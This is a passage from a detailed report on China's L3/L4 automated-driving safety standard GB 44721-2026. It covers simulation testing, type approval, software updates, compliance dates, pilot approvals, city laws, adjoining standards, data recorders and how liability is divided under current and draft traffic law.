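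A first amendment to the road-test standard, GB/T 44719, is open for public consultation, with a proposed start date of 1 July 2027, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*. MIIT's announcement cites GB/T 44719 without a year. If GB 44721-2026 does the same, the latest version would normally apply, so a manufacturer that prepares with the 2024 version may have to repeat some of its work.

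### Showing that a simulation is credible

GB/T 47025, issued on 28 January 2026, is China's first national standard for testing automated driving by simulation. It covers the test procedure and the credibility of the software tools. Sidley found that the February draft of GB 44721 set additional requirements for simulation.

The electric bicycle test shows why manufacturers need simulation. Eight speeds for the car, ten for the bicycle, 20 distances at which the bicycle appears and ten positions for the van make 16,000 combinations. If each test took ten minutes, a track team working eight hours a day would need 333 days to cover them in dry weather and daylight alone.

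Under UN guidelines on testing automated driving, an assessor judges a simulation's credibility by five properties: its capability (what it can simulate), accuracy (how closely its results match measurements), correctness (whether its code and data are sound), usability (whether its users have the right training) and fitness for purpose (whether it suits the claim it supports).

Accuracy is the easiest of these to measure, and the manufacturer can use repeated runs to work out how large a safety margin it needs. Suppose that in the electric bicycle test the car stops an average of 1.5 m from the dummy in ten track runs, but 2 m away in simulation. The simulation then overstates the gap by 0.5 m on average. If the error in single runs differs from that average by up to 0.4 m, it can reach 0.9 m, so the manufacturer should treat any simulated gap below 0.9 m as a possible collision. If 60 of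 the 16,000 simulated runs end in a crash and another 140 leave less than 0.9 m, the manufacturer has 200 cases to explain or repeat on a track.

That margin holds only for conditions like those of the comparison. Ten runs on dry asphalt give no evidence about the error on a wet road, where the tyre model matters much more. The laboratory should also withhold some track results until the manufacturer has finished adjusting the simulation, because a model tuned to reproduce ten known results can still predict an eleventh badly.

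Many simulations also leave out the sensors. They give the driving software a list of objects with exact positions, as if the cameras and radar had detected everything. This is a fair test of the car's decisions, but a car could pass all 16,000 runs and still miss a cyclist in dark clothing. To test perception as well, the manufacturer has to simulate the camera image or feed in real recordings, and show that the software makes the same mistakes with them as it does on the road.

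### What counts as one vehicle type

A laboratory tests a few cars, but the approval covers every car of the same type. According to LexisNexis China, the June draft added criteria for deciding whether vehicles are of the same type. A likely model for these criteria is UN Regulation No. 157, which treats vehicles as one type if they do not differ in essential aspects such as the design of the automated system and any vehicle features that significantly affect its performance.

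Two cars can therefore run the same software and still be different types. If a manufacturer moves its system from a saloon to a tall van, the sensors sit higher and have a larger blind area close to the bumper, and the heavier vehicle may take longer to stop. Changing the seat fabric affects neither the blind area nor the braking.

Software updates complicate approval because they can change a car remotely after it has been approved. MIIT's 2021 opinions on market access for intelligent connected vehicles prohibit companies from adding or updating automated driving functions by software without approval. A mandatory standard, GB 44496-2024, sets requirements for how manufacturers manage updates. Under an amendment, it applies to vehicle types whose makers apply for approval on or after 1 July 2026.

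The table applies the 2021 rule and the UN definition to some invented changes. An authority might decide a borderline case differently.

| Change to an approved L3 car | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| New music player on the central screen | No new approval, if the automated driving system is unaffected |
| Better recognition of stationary lorries | Approval of the update, with the affected tests repeated |
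| Top speed raised from 100 to 120 km/h | Approval, with new evidence on detection, braking and takeover |
| Radar from another supplier | Possibly a new type, depending on how the radar performs |

The second row shows the difficulty with a strict rule. An update that prevents crashes with lorries is urgent, but it could also make the car brake for bridges. While the authority reviews the update, the manufacturer can disable the system on the affected roads. Customers then lose a function for some weeks, but nobody drives with a known defect.

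The effects of small updates can also add up. If each of 20 updates delays braking by 0.02 seconds, no single delay looks important, but together they add 0.4 seconds, during which a car at 120 km/h travels 13 m. Assessors should compare each new version with the one the laboratory tested as well as with the previous release.

### When the standard starts to apply

The standard takes effect on 1 July 2027, but the June draft set different compliance dates for new and existing models. According to Zhang, a model whose manufacturer applies for type approval on or after that date must comply immediately. A model that already has approval must comply from 1 July 2028, the start of the 13th month after the standard takes effect.

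SESEC describes the same provision as a 13-month grace period, which would move the second date to 1 August 2028. Zhang also calls it a one-year transition, which fits 1 July 2028. MIIT's announcement of the final standard gives only the 2027 date, so the source for the 2028 date is still the draft.

| Example | Date by which it must comply under the June draft |
|---|---|
| New model, application on 1 September 2027 | Immediately |
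| Model approved in March 2027 | 1 July 2028 |
| Car of that model sold to a customer in May 2028 | None under this provision, because type approval governs manufacture and sale |

A manufacturer would gain little by rushing an application through before July 2027, since the model would need the same safety case and tests a year later. Rushing might even cost more, because engineers would have to add backup equipment or driver monitoring to a car already in production.

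The draft does not make clear which rules apply to a model whose manufacturer applies for approval in June 2027 and receives it in October. Read literally, the application would not be new on 1 July, so the older rules would apply at first. But the model would not yet have approval on that date, so an authority could insist on the new standard.

### How far a car would have to drive to prove its safety

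Even a long road test gives almost no evidence about deaths, because fatal crashes are rare. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the American research institute RAND, calculates how far vehicles would have to drive to provide that evidence. It starts from the American rate for human drivers of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

If a system's true death rate per mile is *r*, the chance that it drives *n* miles without a death is about e^(−*rn*). To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is no higher than the human one, this chance must be at most 5 per cent when *r* equals the human rate:

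*n* = ln 20 / *r* = 3.0 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

That is about 442 million kilometres without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour (about 40 km/h) would take 12.5 years to drive that far. A 200-hour approval test at 60 km/h covers 12,000 km, less than one thirty-thousandth of the distance.

One death would raise the distance needed to about 435 million miles, though it would not prove the system unsafe. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles. The calculation also assumes that the software stays the same throughout, but a manufacturer would release dozens of updates in twelve years.

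The Chinese benchmark makes the task even harder because it excludes drunk and distracted drivers. If competent and attentive drivers had two-thirds of the average death rate, the distance would grow by half, to about 412 million miles.

Injuries are common enough to measure sooner. At the American rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, a system would need to drive 3.9 million miles without one. That is still too far for an approval test, but a thousand robotaxis each driving 200 km a day would cover it in about a month. A low injury rate does not prove a low death rate, because a system could avoid nearly all minor collisions in city traffic and still fail in some rare way at motorway speed.

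### How the safety case fills the gap

Mu Zi describes the standard as a minimum condition for market entry, not a guarantee of zero risk. The confirmation tests can support even that minimum only when combined with the checks of the company and its safety case. MIIT's announcement puts those two checks first, with laboratory testing done "on this basis". The manufacturer makes the general claim about safety, and the laboratory checks whether the vehicle behaves as the manufacturer predicts in the safety case.

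A laboratory that records only passes and failures would lose much of this evidence. Suppose the file lists the camera's detection range for a stationary car as 100 m, but the laboratory measures 92 m. The test car still stops in time, so it passes, even though the listed range is wrong. Every other part of the safety case that relies on the 100 m figure then needs rechecking, including the parts that cover situations the laboratory never tested.

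Laboratories can also check the manufacturer's results by sampling. If a file contains 16,000 simulated runs and the laboratory repeats 50 chosen at random, it has a 92 per cent chance of catching at least one error when 5 per cent of the results are wrong. If only one result in 1,000 is wrong, the chance falls to 5 per cent. Sampling can therefore reveal widespread errors caused by careless or dishonest work, but it will seldom find a single mistake in an otherwise accurate file.

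Judgement is still needed, because sampling hazards from the file cannot reveal those missing from it. The laboratory can look for missing hazards by adding a few situations of its own, especially where the manufacturer's argument depends on something never happening.

### Can a manufacturer train for the tests?

The test standards are public and the scenarios are uniform, so manufacturers know what to expect and can rehearse.

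In earlier crash tests, some manufacturers strengthened only the side of the car that was tested. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in the United States began crashing cars into a barrier at the front corner on the driver's side, and manufacturers strengthened their cars to pass. In 2016 the institute ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs. All seven had earned its top rating on the driver's side, but only one did as well on the passenger's side.

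A learned driving model could become specialised in the same way without anyone intending it. If engineers rehearse on the laboratory's own track, the model may learn to react to the dummy's plain clothing or the moving platform beneath it. It would then brake later for a real cyclist than for the dummy. Deliberate cheating is also possible. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected official emissions tests and fully controlled pollution only during them. American regulators exposed it in 2015.

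Rehearsing for a test does less harm when the test covers a wide range of situations. Two recommended standards from 2025, GB/T 46896 and GB/T 46958, adapt international standards on test scenarios. In the international vocabulary, a logical scenario gives ranges of values, while a concrete scenario fixes each value. A laboratory could publish the ranges and draw the exact values on the day of the test, for example a cut-in at any speed from 40 to 120 km/h with a gap between 8 and 20 m. To pass reliably, the manufacturer would have to build a car that handles cut-ins well in general.

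Random draws can be unfair, because one car might get a gap of 18 m and a competitor 9 m. Under the first UN driver model, a car travelling at 60 km/h needs a gap of about 10 m to avoid hitting a car travelling at 40 km/h, so the competitor might fail a test that the model driver would also have failed. The laboratory could discard such draws or judge the car only by how much it slowed before impact. Either way, it has to decide beforehand what a competent and attentive driver could have done.

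## The other Chinese rules an automated vehicle must meet

A vehicle model that meets the product requirements in GB 44721-2026 can obtain type approval, but approval does not give anyone a general right to use the automated driving system on public roads or to carry paying passengers. A commercial service needs other permissions under rules such as Shanghai's 2026 testing and demonstration measures. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, the vehicle must appear in MIIT's product catalogue and have proper registration documents, and the operator needs a road transport qualification and an operating permit for the vehicle.

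### Test permits

Companies need test permits to drive prototypes on public roads. National rules in force since September 2021 set the procedure, which cities administer. A company first tests its vehicles, then carries people or goods as a demonstration, and may later charge for the service. Jiangmen, Jining and Xinjiang generally require 240 hours or 1,000 km of automated driving before a vehicle moves from testing to demonstration.

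经济参考报's *L3准入试点扩容 多要素推动自动驾驶商业化落地* (2026) reports that Guo Shougang, who heads the MIIT department responsible for vehicles, gave national totals on 22 October 2026 of more than 20,000 test permits, 57,000 km of open test roads and 220 million km of testing. Kalra and Paddock calculated that one unchanged system would have to drive about twice that distance to show that it is no deadlier than American drivers, but the Chinese total combines many systems and software versions.

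The thresholds for driverless service are also modest. Pingshan, a district of Shenzhen, generally requires 15,000 km of local testing before a company may leave the driver's seat empty, and up to five matching cars can share that distance. The company then needs 8,000 km of driverless testing before it can start demonstrations, and each car needs 240 hours or 1,000 km of driverless demonstration before it can join a commercial pilot. If each car drives 200 km a day, five cars could finish the initial testing in 15 days, and one car could complete the other two stages in 45 days, not counting approvals.

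These distances are far too short to measure injury rates, but they can show whether a car can handle the local roads without constant intervention, which is useful to know before removing the driver.

### The pilot of November 2023

On 17 November 2023, MIIT and the ministries for public security, housing and transport opened a national route for L3 and L4 models that were ready for mass production. Duan and colleagues describe the procedure, which has five main steps:

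1. A carmaker and a "user entity", the company that will run the cars, apply together with the consent of the city government.
2. The provincial authorities review the application, and the four ministries choose which applicants enter the pilot.
3. The carmaker tests the model under the supervision of local authorities, while a technical body appointed by MIIT evaluates the plan, the testing and the results.
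4. The carmaker applies to MIIT for product approval. The permit states how long it lasts and where it applies.
5. The user entity registers the cars with the city's police and begins using them in the permitted area.

The ministries announced the first nine consortia in June 2024. A robotaxi company, a mobility platform or a driving-software company could in principle act as the user entity, but a private motorist could not. The 2023 guide allows only the approved entity to use the cars and forbids it to transfer their registration during the pilot. The entity must also buy at least five million yuan of accident insurance for each car, on top of the compulsory policy. An electronic fence or similar technology must prevent the system from switching on outside the permitted roads.

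Under the guide, the person in the driving seat of a Level 3 vehicle is a trained safety officer with at least three years' driving experience. Unlike an ordinary L3 user, the officer must monitor the vehicle and its surroundings while the system drives. The pilot can therefore provide evidence of how well the system drives, but little about how a private owner would respond to a takeover request after reading for half an hour.

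Police may alert the city after an automated driving system in the pilot causes three traffic violations that each carry at least three penalty points, or two crashes for which it bears at least equal responsibility. If the city finds a hazard, the companies must stop using that version of the system on every car of the same model. The model is removed from the pilot if the system causes, and bears the main responsibility for, a crash that kills one person or seriously injures three.

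That last rule suits a small fleet but would not work for a large one, which would need a rule that takes distance into account. If a million cars each drove 10,000 km a year on the system, there would be about 68 deaths a year at the death rate of human drivers in the United States. At a tenth of that rate there would still be about seven, and the system might well be to blame for one of them.

### The first two L3 models

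MIIT approved the first two models on 15 December 2025, just over two years after the pilot opened. *China grants first-ever L3 autonomous driving approvals* (Ma, 2025) gives their limits, and *China Grants Road Access to First Batch of L3 Automated Driving Vehicles* (Luo, 2025) gives their trade names. The last row of the table uses the earlier formula for an unanswered takeover request, with braking at 4 m/s².

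| | Deepal SL03 (Changan) | Arcfox Alpha S (BAIC) |
|---|---|---|
| City | Chongqing | Beijing |
| Top speed under L3 | 50 km/h | 80 km/h |
| Driving | One lane, in traffic jams | One lane |
| Roads | Named sections, including the inner ring expressway | Named sections, including the Daxing airport expressway |
| Distance for an unanswered request and a stop | 163 m | 284 m |

At 120 km/h the same sequence takes 472 m. Low speed also makes a crash less severe, since a car at 50 km/h has about a sixth of the kinetic energy it has at 120 km/h. But the Deepal's system is useful only in slow traffic. When the jam clears, the car must either stay at 50 km/h or hand control to the person in the driving seat.

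Beijing issued its first L3 plates on 23 December to three Arcfox cars (Beijing Municipal Government, *Beijing Issues First Batch of L3 Dedicated License Plates*, 2025). Sun Hang told Xinhua that the conditions confined automated driving to typical, low-risk situations (Tang and Zhou, 2025). An expert at the Equipment Industry Development Center, which works under MIIT, said that the approvals were not a broad liberalisation (Ma, *L3 autonomous driving takes to city streets*, 2026).

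Both permits describe driving in a single lane, but the February 2026 draft of GB 44721 required an L3 system to be able to change lanes when nobody takes over. The two cars may already have this ability. If they do not, and the final standard keeps the requirement, their makers will have to add it by July 2028 to keep producing the models, based on the transition dates in the June draft.

### Later approvals

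The second round was still under way when Guo spoke in October 2026, and the only approvals mentioned were those of December 2025. Fu Bingfeng of the carmakers' association told Yicai Global that MIIT would follow a "permit when mature" principle (*China Grants First Open Road Permits to Two L3 Self-Driving EVs*). In Ma's 2026 article, the expert from the equipment centre said the pace would depend on how safe and mature the products were and how well the applicants managed safety. Foreign companies with a Chinese production licence can apply too.

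News of an "L3 permit" can be misleading, because carmakers also need permits to test L3 prototypes. Luo points out that the December approvals differ from the earlier road-testing programmes. Companies use test permits to find out whether their systems work. Product approval follows an official assessment of a production-ready model.

A Changan official told Yicai that over-the-air updates would extend the SL03's function to more roads as policy developed. The 2023 guide lets the user entity decline to install such an update after MIIT has approved it. Cars of the same model could therefore run different versions, and the carmaker has to monitor each one.

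### What city laws add

Cities can regulate where automated vehicles drive, who supervises them and how companies start a service. Shenzhen passed China's first local law on the subject in June 2022 and amended it in 2026. Beijing's law took effect in April 2025, about a month after Wuhan's and Guangzhou's. Several of these laws also cover infrastructure and accident handling. They give companies a more durable basis for investment than a two-year trial notice from a city department.

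Shenzhen's law goes furthest towards a local route to market. Under registration rules in force since March 2026, an L3 or L4 car can qualify if it is listed in either the national product catalogue or Shenzhen's own and is for use within Shenzhen. The manufacturer or seller must connect the car to a government supervision platform and file updates to its automated driving functions. A car listed only in Shenzhen's catalogue would have no right to register in another city, such as Wuhan.

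It is less clear how the local catalogue will work alongside GB 44721-2026. Local laws must normally conform to national ones, but special economic zones such as Shenzhen can adapt some national rules if authorized. It is safest for a manufacturer to assume that its car must meet the standard in Shenzhen too.

Some local rules reflect local roads. Chongqing's law, for example, requires manufacturers to assess automated driving on steep gradients, sharp curves and bridges, in tunnels, and in rain or fog. In Beijing, companies must test with a safety officer before they test without a driver.

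Separate city rules can make companies repeat tests. If ten cities each required 15,000 km of local testing, a company operating in all of them would drive 150,000 km, much of it on similar roads. Jiaxing and Tianjin reduce this repetition through provisions for using test results from elsewhere in China. Some local testing is still worthwhile, because a car that drives well on Beijing's wide ring roads may not do so on Chongqing's ramps.

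### The adjoining technical standards

The table lists the main national rules related to GB 44721-2026 in date order and is based on *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*. Dates marked "proposed" can still change.

| Rule | Subject | Force | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 road-test rules | Test and demonstration permits | Ministry rules | 1 September 2021 |
| 2023 pilot notice | Approval and road use of selected L3 and L4 models | Ministry pilot | 17 November 2023 |
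| GB 44497-2024 | Automated driving data recorder | Mandatory | 1 January 2026 |
| GB 44495-2024 | Cybersecurity | Mandatory | Applications from 1 July 2026 |
| GB 44496-2024 | Software updates | Mandatory | Applications from 1 July 2026 |
| GB 47955-2026 | Level 2 driver assistance | Mandatory | 1 January 2027 |
| GB 44721-2026 | L3 and L4 safety | Mandatory | 1 July 2027 |
| GB 7258-2026 | General vehicle safety | Mandatory | 1 July 2027 |
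| GB 1589-2026 | Vehicle size and weight | Mandatory | 1 July 2027 |
| GB 48319-2026 and GB 48320-2026 | Location and mapping data | Mandatory | 1 October 2027 |
| Automated parking | L3 and L4 parking systems | Draft mandatory standard | Proposed 1 January 2028 |
| Exterior lighting | Lamps showing automated driving | Draft mandatory standard | Proposed 1 January 2028 |
| Vehicle data security | Personal and other important data | Draft mandatory standard | Proposed 1 July 2028 |
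| Traffic-rule tests | Compliance with traffic law | Draft mandatory standard | 12 months after issue |
| Development testing | Validation before approval | Draft ministry notice | Not yet set |

The cybersecurity standard, GB 44495, covers the manufacturer's security management and the car's external connections, communications, updates and data. An attacker who feeds false messages to an automated car could make it brake or choose a dangerous route while no driver is watching. Under the 2023 guide, cars in the pilot must resist forged messages and intrusion through USB and diagnostic ports, and may not contain a serious vulnerability that a recognised industry database published more than six months earlier.

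GB 44496, the software update standard, also covers how the car installs an update. Under the pilot guide, for instance, a car whose update fails must return to a usable earlier version or remain in a safe state, and the manufacturer must keep records of every update until ten years after production ends. GB 44721 covers whether the new version drives safely. An update could arrive intact and install correctly but still make the car brake too late.

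Automated cars must meet GB 7258-2026, the general safety standard for motor vehicles on Chinese roads. It replaces the 2017 edition on the day GB 44721 takes effect. The revised limits on vehicle size, which allow for radars, cameras and antennas, start the same day. Manufacturers planning a Level 3 model for autumn 2027 therefore have to prepare for three new standards at once.

The two standards on location data cover the precise positions and street images that a robotaxi's cameras and lidar record. Chinese law treats collecting some of this data as surveying. Shanghai's surveying law, in force since October 2026, requires companies to send data collected for navigation or map-making directly to an organisation qualified to produce navigation maps, so an operator without that qualification needs a partner that has it.

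### How the Level 2 rule protects the boundary

GB 47955-2026, the mandatory Level 2 standard, requires the car to check that the driver is supervising. This makes it harder for a carmaker to avoid the Level 3 requirements by selling a very capable system as Level 2 and letting drivers discover that they can ignore the road. A car sold this way would need no Level 3 safety case, and the driver would remain responsible for supervision.

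According to China Daily, the September 2025 draft required the system to detect when drivers take their hands off the wheel or look away, warn them, and safely disengage if they do not respond. After repeated lapses, or after the car had to step in because the driver was inattentive, the draft required the system to stay off for at least 30 minutes.

This gives manufacturers a fairly clear choice. They can make the car monitor the driver's hands and eyes and sell the system as Level 2, or let the driver look away and meet the full Level 3 requirements. Capability alone does not separate the levels. According to Gasgoo's *Draft for Approval of Mandatory National Standard*, the April 2026 draft covered Level 2 systems that change lanes, pass obstacles and handle junctions and roundabouts. The June draft for Level 3 did not require systems to handle roundabouts.

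Monitoring has limits, because a driver can face the road with both hands on the wheel and think about something else. The Level 2 rules may also start applying to new models at least six months after the Level 3 rules do. The April draft of the Level 2 rules gave new models 13 months after the standard took effect and existing models 25 months. If the final version kept those periods, they would end in early 2028 and early 2029.

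Advertising can undo the effect of the monitoring by teaching drivers to resent the warnings. In April 2025, weeks after the Xiaomi crash in Anhui, MIIT met carmakers and told them not to exaggerate their driver assistance or advertise it falsely, and to make its limits clear. A salesperson who promises "zero takeover" in a Level 2 car also contradicts the standard for that car.

Enforcement started before the Level 2 standard took effect. In August 2026, MIIT and three other agencies began a one-year campaign on vehicle quality. It includes checks on whether marketing matches what a product can do, and whether companies have adequately tested their assistance and automated functions and considered foreseeable misuse. These checks matter for cars already on sale, because a new technical standard may not apply to them for years.

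### Rules still in draft

On 20 October 2026, MIIT opened consultation on a group of draft standards, with comments due by 19 December. The draft on automated parking covers L3 and L4 parking systems, which GB 44721 leaves out, and has its own requirements for safety documents, data recording, and physical and simulated tests. If it takes effect in January 2028 as proposed, L3 and L4 parking will have no dedicated mandatory safety standard for the first six months after GB 44721 takes effect, although a recommended standard on parking performance already exists.

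The lighting draft would allow blue-green lamps on cars whose Level 3 or higher system meets GB 44721. The lamps would be on only while the system is driving, and the driver could not switch them by hand. Police could then tell whether a person reading at the wheel was breaking the law. Cars with only Level 2 systems could not have these lamps, so the draft would also help keep the levels distinct.

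If other drivers learn that a car showing the lamps always gives way, they could cut in front of it more often. The draft permits the lamps but doesn't require them, so manufacturers could wait for evidence before fitting them. However, a local law in Huzhou already requires external lights that show when a car is driving itself. The national rule would have to specify whether cars that use another colour to meet Huzhou's requirement must change their lamps.

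The data security draft would turn a recommended standard into a mandatory one. It covers personal information, data that the authorities classify as important, and exceptions to individual consent. L3 cars pose a particular difficulty because they must monitor the driver to check that he or she can take over. The manufacturer needs the result of that check, such as "eyes closed for four seconds", but may not need to store the video.

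A draft notice on development testing, which MIIT and three other agencies published on 10 October 2026, could affect launch dates more than any of these standards. It proposes at least 30,000 km of reliability testing, and at least a year of environmental testing that includes two winters and one summer. A car driving 500 km a day would cover the distance in 60 days, so the length of a test programme would depend mainly on the seasonal requirement. A programme that began in December 2026 could end in February 2028, but one that began in March 2027 would miss the winter of 2026–27 and run until early 2029.

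A long schedule would reveal faults that short tests miss, such as seals that crack after a freeze or cameras that mist up in humid heat. It is less suited to driving software, which can change many times in two years. The final notice would need to specify which results remain valid after an update, or companies might delay safety improvements to avoid repeating tests.

### The plan for 2030

Nine central agencies issued a development plan for the industry in September 2026. By 2030 they want vehicles with automated driving to be in large-scale use, and "highly automated driving", the Chinese name for Level 4, to be in use on motorways, urban expressways and some city streets. The plan also calls for changes to the laws on vehicle approval, road traffic, transport, surveying and insurance.

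An earlier target gives reason for caution about reaching Level 4 on motorways by 2030. Duan and colleagues note that a 2020 strategy by 11 ministries and agencies aimed for large-scale production of L3 vehicles by 2025. By the end of that year, two models had been approved, and the top permitted speed was 80 km/h. The industry is better prepared this time, with a mandatory standard and a working approval procedure, but it would still have to move from supervised L3 cars on a few named roads to cars that need no driver in about four years.

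## Who answers for a violation or a crash

GB 44721-2026 sets safety requirements for vehicles and their manufacturers. Traffic law, product law and the courts, rather than the standard, determine who pays a fine or compensates an injured person. A bill before China's legislature would change some of the rules.

Suppose an L3 car with its system active hits a van at 100 km/h on a motorway. The van was stopped at the end of a queue, and its driver, who did nothing wrong, suffers losses of one million yuan. Consider two versions of the crash, one in which the system drives until the impact and another in which the person in the driver's seat grabs the wheel about two seconds before it.

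### What the car has recorded

GB 44497-2024, in force since 1 January 2026, sets requirements for automated driving data recorders. The details below come from the drafting note for the 2022 consultation draft, 汽标委智能网联汽车分标委's *GB《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶数据记录系统》（征求意见稿）编制说明*, and the final standard may differ.

The recorder works while the automated driving system is active. In cars and light goods vehicles it may save data only when something triggers it. Buses and heavier lorries must record continuously, because the drafters could not agree on a common crash trigger for them.

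| Trigger | What a triggered recorder saves |
|---|---|
| A collision, or a braking demand from the system above 5 m/s² | Continuous data from up to 15 seconds before the event to 5 seconds after it |
| System switched on, exit, takeover request, minimum risk manoeuvre, severe failure, or use of the on/off control | Data for that moment only |

At 100 km/h, 15 seconds of data cover the last 417 m. The data include the car's speed, the system's steering and braking commands, and the type, position and speed of the objects it detected. They also show whether the driver was in the seat, belted and able to take over, and how the driver used the pedals and steering wheel. The data exclude weather because the drafters found that cars could not measure it reliably.

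The recorder also saves outside images, but the minimum required quality is low. With 900,000 pixels across a 100-degree view, a van 100 m away would be only about 15 pixels wide. The saved object list is therefore better evidence of what the system had detected.

The draft sets minimum storage capacities but no fixed retention period. A triggered recorder must hold records of at least five collisions or near-collisions, and a continuous one must hold at least eight hours of driving. New data then overwrite the oldest, so police who wait a day to examine a busy lorry may find the crash record overwritten. A triggered recorder may erase its locked records of serious crashes only when they fill the memory and the manufacturer has stored copies on its own servers, after which the manufacturer may hold the only copy.

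The draft requires either a standard port or a publicly documented way for third parties to extract the data, so that investigators depend less on the company. The recorder must also reveal tampering. But the draft gives new models until the 25th month after the standard takes effect to meet the rules on images, backup power and data extraction. If the final text kept that period, an L3 model submitted for approval in autumn 2027 could lack all three.

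### Who pays under the present law

The Road Traffic Safety Law dates from 2004. Legislators amended individual provisions in 2007, 2011 and 2021, according to China Daily's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles in draft road safety law* (2026), but the law still assumes that a person drives. In *自动驾驶汽车法律规制中“驾驶人”概念的重塑* (2025), Guo Xuanchen explains that the authorities first identify the driver, then ask whether that person breached a duty. When a system is driving, they may be unable to identify a driver.

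In the example, the L3 car's compulsory insurer pays first, up to the 200,000 yuan limit set in 2020, which leaves 800,000 yuan. In a collision between two motor vehicles, the party at fault pays the rest. But if the L3 user was reading, as the system allowed, it is hard to say what the user did wrong.

The van driver can also bring a product liability claim against the car's producer or seller. Under the Civil Code, a producer must compensate people harmed by a defective product even if the producer was not careless. But the van driver has to show that the car had a defect and that the defect caused the harm.

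The Product Quality Law defines a defect as an unreasonable danger to people or property, and adds that where a national safety standard exists, a defect means failing to meet it. A car that breaches GB 44721-2026 would therefore be defective.

It is less certain that a car which meets the standard has no defect, though a manufacturer could argue this from the same words. The van driver could reply that a laboratory tests only a small number of situations, and that the standard prohibits unreasonable safety risks. Approval would probably not protect the manufacturer of a system that repeatedly failed to detect stationary vans, but the statute does not clearly rule it out.

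### What the Supreme People's Court added

On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on disputes involving artificial intelligence. Article 11 of the opinion covers crashes. Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the opinion is a judicial policy document. It creates no new law, but courts give such documents considerable weight.

The opinion makes fault-based liability the default for harm involving AI, so a claimant must normally show that the defendant was careless. The default doesn't apply where a statute provides otherwise, as the product liability rules do. Article 11 confirms that people injured by a defective automated car can claim under those rules.

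Article 11 also covers crashes caused by both a vehicle defect and a driver's mistake. The injured person can then claim against the driver and the producer or seller. The opinion relies on Article 1172 of the Civil Code, under which each party pays according to its share of responsibility, or they pay equally if the court cannot determine the shares. If a court put 70 per cent of the van driver's remaining loss of 800,000 yuan on the manufacturer, the manufacturer would owe 560,000 yuan and the other driver 240,000.

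This rule on combined causes mentions only cars with driver assistance. Liu Xi suggests in the National Business Daily article *“临危甩锅”成历史！最高法首份涉人工智能司法裁判规则出台* (2026) that it could put an end to systems that "dump the blame" by switching off a second before impact. That may be right for Level 2, where the driver need no longer expect to bear the whole loss if the car was defective. For Level 3, a court could apply Article 1172 directly, but the opinion gives no guidance on how to judge a person who was allowed to look away.

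The court says in its announcement, *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026), that the opinion leaves open, until judges have more experience, matters on which consensus is still difficult.

The clearest gain for injured people is better access to evidence. Courts may require manufacturers, sellers, operators and others who control the data to produce true and complete driving records. CCTV's report *最高法明确智能驾驶汽车致损责任承担规则* (2026) adds that courts may do so only "within the necessary scope". A manufacturer might argue that its detection logs are trade secrets and offer only the recorder's entries. If a party refuses without good reason to produce records it controls, Chinese evidence rules let the court accept the other side's account of what the records contain.

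The order gives data to the claimant but does not shift the burden of proof. Ji Xuehong, an automotive researcher at North China University of Technology, told Liu's newspaper that the better-informed party should carry more of that burden. An injured van driver would otherwise have to pay an expert to find a defect in software that only the manufacturer fully understands.

### The draft traffic law

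The legislature published a draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law on 28 August 2026, three days after its first reading. MLex's *China seeks feedback on road-safety law revision covering autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes it as the country's first dedicated statutory framework for autonomous vehicles. The comment period closed on 26 September. Chinese bills normally go through three readings, and this one was still a first-reading draft on 21 November, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*. The draft leaves its effective date blank.

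Articles 95 to 103 deal with automated vehicles. An automated car counts as an ordinary car while its system is off, so its legal treatment would change whenever the system turns on or off.

Under Article 96, a vehicle model must pass a traffic-rule compliance test when its maker applies for permission to produce or import it. The police ministry is organising work on a mandatory standard that would set the test's content and methods. The project began in January 2026 on an 18-month schedule, and the standard would take effect 12 months after publication under the current proposal. If the project keeps to schedule, the standard would apply from about summer 2028, a year after GB 44721-2026. A laboratory that falsified results would face a fine of up to 200,000 yuan and could lose its qualification.

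If an automated car breaks a traffic rule while its system is active, Article 97 holds the manufacturer or importer responsible. A company that believes the violation was unrelated to the system has to prove it, for example by showing that the person in the driving seat had pressed the accelerator.

The draft sets fines of 50 to 200 yuan for most driving violations and up to 500 yuan in serious cases. If a software error made 10,000 cars each cross a solid line once, fines of 200 yuan would total two million yuan, which a large carmaker could easily afford. A company also has no driving licence for the police to suspend. Article 103 leaves the procedure to later rules, which will have to specify whether the police treat such an error as 10,000 small violations or one large problem.

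Under Article 101, the police ministry and other agencies would assess the risks of automated driving functions, and the authorities could order a company to suspend or stop the use of a dangerous system. They could also require recalls, repairs, refunds and compensation.

Article 98 lets the police retrieve a car's data after a crash that happens while the system is active, and requires the manufacturer to cooperate. If the police need a technical examination, they must use a qualified institution. Under Article 87, which covers all crashes, the parties have three days after receiving an examination report to request a new examination, which gives an injured person very little time to find an expert who can check a radar log for errors.

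*Insurance.* Article 99 requires compulsory liability insurance for automated vehicles but leaves the details to the State Council, China's cabinet. It does not specify whether the owner or the manufacturer pays the premium. The draft only encourages manufacturers, importers, owners and managers to buy commercial cover as well. The details matter to victims because, if an insurer paid the van driver quickly and then recovered the money from the manufacturer, the driver would not have to prove a defect in court.

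The chapter does not distinguish L3 from L4, and none of its nine articles covers what an L3 user must do after a takeover request. Elsewhere, the draft requires the driver to stop after a crash, help the injured and put out warning signs, but it does not assign these duties to anyone when a robotaxi is empty.

### If the system drove until the impact

Suppose the recorder shows that the system first detected the van at 60 m, began braking 0.3 seconds later at 6 m/s² and hit it at about 44 km/h. The June 2026 draft of GB 44721 reportedly requires detection at 103 m at this speed, and braking from there at about 4 m/s² would have avoided the crash. The van driver has strong evidence of a defect, though one late detection does not prove that the model as a whole fails the standard. If the manufacturer shows that a lorry hid the van until just before the system detected it, the question would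 be whether a competent and attentive driver would have left more room.

Under the draft law, the manufacturer would also be responsible for any traffic violation, such as failing to keep a safe distance. This would cost it at most a few hundred yuan and would not by itself determine who owes the other 800,000 yuan.

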